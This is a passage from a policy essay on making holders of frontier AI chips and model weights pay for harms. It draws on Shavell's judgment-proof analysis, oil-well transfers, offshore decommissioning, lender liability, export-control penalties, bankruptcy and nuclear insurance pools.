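
The threat of damages makes a holder careful only if it has enough money to lose. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyses injurers who are "judgment proof", meaning that they can't pay in full what a court orders them to pay. A company with $50 million in assets loses $50 million whether it causes $50 million or $1 billion of harm, so it has no financial reason to care about any harm beyond the first $50 million.

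In Shavell's model, a company spends *x* on care, which leaves a chance *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *L*. The best level of care for society keeps the total of both costs as low as possible:

$$x + p(x)\,L$$

A company with assets *y* smaller than *L* instead minimises

$$x + p(x)\,y$$

Suppose a security measure costs a company $2 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. The measure saves society $10 million a year on average. The company's gain depends on its assets and the liability rule. Under strict liability, it pays whenever it causes an accident. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, which here means adopting the security measure.

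| Company's assets | Yearly saving under strict liability | Yearly saving under negligence | Worth $2 million to the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $0.5 million | $1 million | No |
| $150 million | $1.5 million | $3 million | Only under negligence |
| $1 billion | $10 million | $20 million | Yes |

A negligence rule gives the middle company a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, because reasonable care frees it from liability altogether, whereas under strict liability care only makes an accident less likely. This advantage depends on courts knowing what counts as reasonable care, which is harder to determine for securing model weights than for driving a car.

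Insurance could fill the gap, but the $50 million company has little reason to buy it. With the security measure in place, full cover at a fair price would cost $10 million a year, and 95 percent of that would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on its victims. If the law required the company to insure, adopting the measure would cut its premium from $20 million to $10 million, so it would adopt the measure. Shavell warns that this works only if insurers can observe how careful a company is. If they can't, the company pays the same premium either way and may take even less care than before, since its own $50 million is no longer at risk. Insurers can inspect a data centre's locks and access logs, but they would find it much harder to judge whether a model has hidden loyalties.

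Another remedy is to require holders to have a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that such rules may wrongly exclude people with few assets. A laboratory that could easily pay $10 million a year for the expected harm might not have $1 billion in assets. This is a serious drawback for a policy meant to limit concentration, because the requirement would exclude many newcomers but not the largest companies.

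The special-purpose vehicles that own many clusters resemble the $50 million company much more than a large laboratory. Their lenders also usually get paid before anyone the cluster has harmed. In the earlier example of a $70 million debt on chips worth $100 million, an unrestricted sale would leave at most $14.7 million for victims, and a sale delayed nine months for approval would leave them nothing. Congress could put victims ahead of lenders, who would then lend less.

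### Selling the risk to a company with little to lose

Free transfer makes the judgment-proof problem worse. A laboratory with $5 billion in assets that faces a 1 percent yearly chance of causing $1 billion of harm expects to pay $10 million a year. A company with $50 million in assets and the same risk expects to pay only $500,000, because it cannot pay more than it has. The second company can therefore offer up to $9.5 million a year more for the same system, even if it runs the system no better.

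Operators of old American oil and gas wells face the same incentive. They have to plug a well at the end of its life to keep it from leaking. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) examines whether companies sell wells to buyers that can run them more cheaply or to buyers that will never pay for plugging.

NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) followed hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. In a typical year, 8 percent of wells changed operators. Low-value wells changed hands more often and tended to go to smaller companies. Five years after a sale, sold wells that no longer produced were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than similar unsold wells.

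The buyer's size explains only part of this. Small companies were about 4 percentage points less likely than large ones to plug wells that had not changed hands, but about 9 points less likely to plug wells they had bought from large companies. Some of the difference may come from which wells large companies choose to sell. Wells sold to small companies were also more likely to keep producing, though in lower volumes, which is evidence for the more innocent motive.

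In Colorado, The Colorado Sun (2025) traced wells from Koch, a large industrial group, to the company 31 Operating and then to KT Resources. An environmental lawyer told the newspaper that such sales are part of a strategy to leave the state with the bill. Since 2022, Colorado has required operators to post enough money to plug their wells, and buyers must receive enough to plug the wells they take over. The state also charges $115 a well to raise $5 million a year for abandoned wells, which would plug 50 a year if each cost $100,000.

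Legislators can easily set the required deposit too low. New Mexico's State Land Office had accepted bonds of $10,000 to $25,000 for what could be hundreds of wells. In September 2026 it raised the minimum to $150,000, the first increase in 40 years (KANW, *New Mexico State Land Office finalizes increased bonding requirements*, 2026). The office estimates that plugging one well costs $100,000 or more. A legislative committee estimated that 1,400 wells would cost the state $700 million to $1.6 billion, or at least $500,000 each, so the new minimum might not cover even one. Industry groups dispute the office's power to make the rule, and the office has asked a court to confirm that power.

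### Making earlier owners stay liable

The US government also pursues offshore oil and gas companies that have already sold their interest in a lease. A company that drills a well on a federal offshore lease remains potentially liable forever for removing it, even after selling its interest (World Oil, 2021). Under the regulation reproduced in *What is the effect of an assignment of a lease* (FindLaw, 2025), the seller remains liable for obligations that arose before the government approved the transfer. A former regulator writes in *Revisions to decommissioning financial assurance regulations are well intended* (Bud's Offshore Energy, 2026) that this rule, which his office added to the regulations in 1997, discourages companies from selling leases to escape the clean-up.

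The government can go straight to whichever earlier owner has the money, rather than starting with the most recent seller. In a 2023 rule, the offshore safety regulator, BSEE, dropped a proposal that would have made it pursue earlier owners in reverse chronological order.

Collecting from earlier owners can be slow. The Hogan and Houchin oil platforms off California have had no operator since 2020, when the last leaseholder, Signal, gave the lease back to the government. BSEE ordered earlier owners to remove everything. Devon Energy (2021), ConocoPhillips and OXY challenged the order. They argue that the duty to remove the platforms arose only when Signal gave up the lease, 29 years after they had sold it, and that the 1997 rule came too late to bind them. The case has lasted more than five years, according to Bud's Offshore Energy.

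The dispute also matters for newer leases, because the government wants to rely on earlier owners instead of deposits. The offshore leasing agency, BOEM, proposed in March 2026 to excuse a leaseholder from posting extra security if either it or an earlier owner has a credit rating of at least BB−, three steps below the current minimum (*Risk Management and Financial Assurance for OCS Lease and Grant Obligations*). BOEM expects this to cut the required security by about $6.2 billion. Removing all active offshore facilities would cost an estimated $35 billion to $41 billion, according to Mondaq's *Move To Cut Red Tape For Offshore Oil And Gas Industry* (2026). If Devon and the others win, an earlier owner's good credit rating may be worth little on old leases like theirs.

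Keeping sellers liable after a sale makes more sense for model weights than for chips. A chip carries no trace of what its last owner did with it, so there is little reason to blame the seller for the buyer's misuse. But a hidden flaw in a model passes to the buyer with the weights, and the developer is often best placed to find it. Congress could make the seller liable for flaws that existed at the time of the sale if the buyer can't pay. Developers would then have a reason to avoid buyers with little money, and regulators would have less need to ban sales. However, sellers would probably prefer the richest buyers, so this rule too would favour companies that are already large.

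### Lenders that become holders

A lender that repossesses chips or weights may also become responsible for them. Under American hazardous-waste law, a lender's liability depends heavily on how legislators define its role.

The 1980 Superfund law makes the current owner or operator of a polluted site pay for the clean-up even if someone else caused the pollution. It exempts a lender that has an interest in the site mainly to protect its loan and does not take part in management. The original text left open how much involvement would end the exemption, and whether it still applied once the lender had taken over the property.

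In 1986 a federal court in Maryland held a bank liable for a polluted site that it had taken over after a default and owned for nearly four years. The clean-up cost the government more than $550,000, and the bank had lent only $335,000. In 1990, in a case about the lender Fleet Factors, a federal appeals court reasoned that a lender could be liable if its role in a company's finances gave it the capacity to influence waste disposal, even if it never did so. Under that reasoning, a bank increased its risk of liability by watching its borrower closely.

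Congress narrowed this liability in 1996. A lender is now liable only if it actually takes part in management, for example by taking charge of environmental compliance or of nearly all the daily business. It can monitor a borrower, insist on a clean-up, and keep a business running after a default without becoming liable. In return, it has to try to sell the property at the earliest practicable and commercially reasonable time, allowing for market conditions and legal requirements.

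A similar exemption for chip lenders would fit badly with an outright ban on transfers, since a lender couldn't try to sell. It would fit better with case-by-case approval if the law didn't count the nine months of waiting against the lender. It is harder to decide what the lender may do during that time. Keeping the existing customers and security staff looks like protecting a loan, but a lender that chooses new customers for the whole cluster looks like it is exercising control and should probably have the duties of any other holder.

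No federal statute makes the owner of an AI cluster pay for other people's misuse of it the way the Superfund law makes landowners pay for pollution. A lender that repossesses chips today would mainly be liable for its own carelessness and for breaking rules such as export controls. Weights are riskier to take over than chips, because a thief needs only one copy. A lender could avoid that risk by taking a claim on sale proceeds, and one with stronger rights could have an approved custodian hold the weights.

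### Penalties for forbidden transfers

A lender can break export law without repossessing anything. General Prohibition 10 of the export regulations bars anyone from financing or servicing a controlled item while knowing that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. The rule also applies to foreign banks. BIS's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions* (2024) appears to be the first formal indication that BIS might take action against banks directly, according to Paul, Weiss' *Commerce's BIS Issues Guidance to Financial Institutions on Export Control Compliance*.

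"Knowledge" here includes awareness that a violation is highly probable, and BIS may infer knowledge if a bank deliberately avoids finding out. BIS recommends that banks check customers in advance, screen some cross-border payments against lists of restricted parties, and review past deals for warning signs. These signs include a customer that won't identify its owners or the final users, and the last-minute rerouting of a payment from a country of concern. BIS does not expect banks to examine every payment as it happens.

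Suppose a bank has lent $70 million to a data centre in Norway and later learns that the borrower won't reveal who owns its largest tenant. If the bank can't resolve the doubt, BIS recommends that it refuse further transactions with the parties involved. BIS does not say whether that includes collecting instalments on the existing loan. Banks should also report suspicions to the Treasury, and BIS may respond with information that gives the bank the "knowledge" it lacked. The bank may then have to drop the customer.

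Katten advises lenders to ask more about export controls before lending and to treat violations as grounds for default. This lets a lender end the loan, but it may then repossess chips that were already involved in a violation. General Prohibition 10 also covers selling such chips, and BIS says it does not generally authorise deals that the prohibition forbids. The lender could end up with collateral that it can neither sell nor safely finance.

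The June 2026 directive to Anthropic threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Neither that article nor Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* gives an amount, but the export control statute sets maximums. A wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The civil fine for each violation can reach $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The government can also withdraw a company's right to export.

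For an unlawful sale of $100 million of chips, the civil fine could therefore be $200 million. A month's subscription to a model is worth very little, so the fixed amount would apply. If the government counted each foreign customer as a separate violation, 1,000 customers would expose the developer to $300 million in fines. Anthropic could have paid that, since investors had valued it at more than $900 billion, according to Bloomberg. A company with $50 million could lose no more than that to fines, so only the threat of prison would give its managers more to fear. Shavell regards criminal penalties as useful against injurers with few assets, though costly for society to impose.

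### Surrender, deletion and bankruptcy

A holder that may not sell its chips or weights needs some other lawful way to give them up. It could surrender them to a public body, but the law would have to specify whether surrender ends its liability. When Signal gave back its offshore lease, the platforms remained, and the government had to find someone else to remove them. A laboratory that surrenders a cluster should likewise remain liable for harm it caused beforehand. If it surrenders weights, it should also be liable for any copy it kept.

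Deleting the weights would avoid passing them to anyone. A regulator could supervise this in four steps:

1. The developer lists every copy, including backups and copies with cloud companies, partners and outside researchers.
2. Auditors compare the list with storage records and interview the engineers who had access.
3. Each host erases its copies. If a copy is encrypted, whoever controls the keys destroys those too.
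4. The managers sign a statement that no copies remain, with criminal penalties if they lie.

None of this proves that every copy is gone, so the developer should remain liable if one later turns up. A developer about to close should leave behind a deposit or an insurance policy. The deposit could expire after several years, once newer models have made the old one less dangerous.

Bankruptcy is the hardest case, because the trustee who takes over the company's property works for its creditors. If a competitor offers $200 million for the weights and the creditors are owed $1 billion, deleting the weights would cost the creditors 20 cents of every dollar they are owed, so a trustee could hardly do it voluntarily. Current law has no special procedure for a frontier model, so the trustee would normally ask the court to approve a sale to the highest bidder, subject to export controls and antitrust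 law.

A trustee may also abandon property that costs more to keep than it is worth. The Supreme Court limited this power in 1986 in *Midlantic*, a case about a bankrupt waste-oil company. The trustee had abandoned a New York site holding more than 70,000 gallons of contaminated oil, dismissed its guards and shut down its fire-suppression system. The court ruled that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of state laws that reasonably protect public health or safety from identified hazards.

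An abandoned data centre with a frontier model on its disks could be dangerous for much the same reason. But *Midlantic* helps only if a law already requires the holder to protect the weights. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer, and a court might be able to rely on that. The law does not require them to set aside money to continue that protection after they fail.

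### Money set aside in advance

American nuclear operators must provide money for accidents, cleanup and dismantling. As of 2024, each reactor site needed $500 million of insurance for harm to others. If an accident cost more, every operator would have to contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, a pool of about $15 billion across some 95 reactors. An operator generally also needs at least $1.06 billion of insurance to stabilise and clean up its own site. It must separately provide money to dismantle the reactor, usually through a fund outside its control, and it keeps its licence and duties until the regulator accepts that the work is done. If it files for bankruptcy, it must notify the regulator immediately.

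Federal law requires nothing comparable from holders of frontier compute or model weights. The shared pool would be the most useful part to copy, since members pay most of their contributions only after an accident and don't need billions of dollars beforehand. Contributions could also depend on size. If the five leading developers had to cover $10 billion in proportion to the compute they used at the end of 2025, OpenAI would owe about $2.8 billion and SpaceXAI about $1 billion, whereas an equal split would be $2 billion each. But the pool would have only five members, compared with 95 reactors, and an accident that frightened customers away from AI could leave all five short of money at once.

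A fund for closing down a cluster would be much smaller than one for a nuclear reactor, because chips can go to another user and deleting weights costs little. Most of the money would pay for guards and engineers until a buyer or a regulator took over. At the $500,000 a month assumed earlier for a $100 million cluster, nine months would cost $4.5 million. Even a small newcomer could probably deposit that much when it bought the chips.
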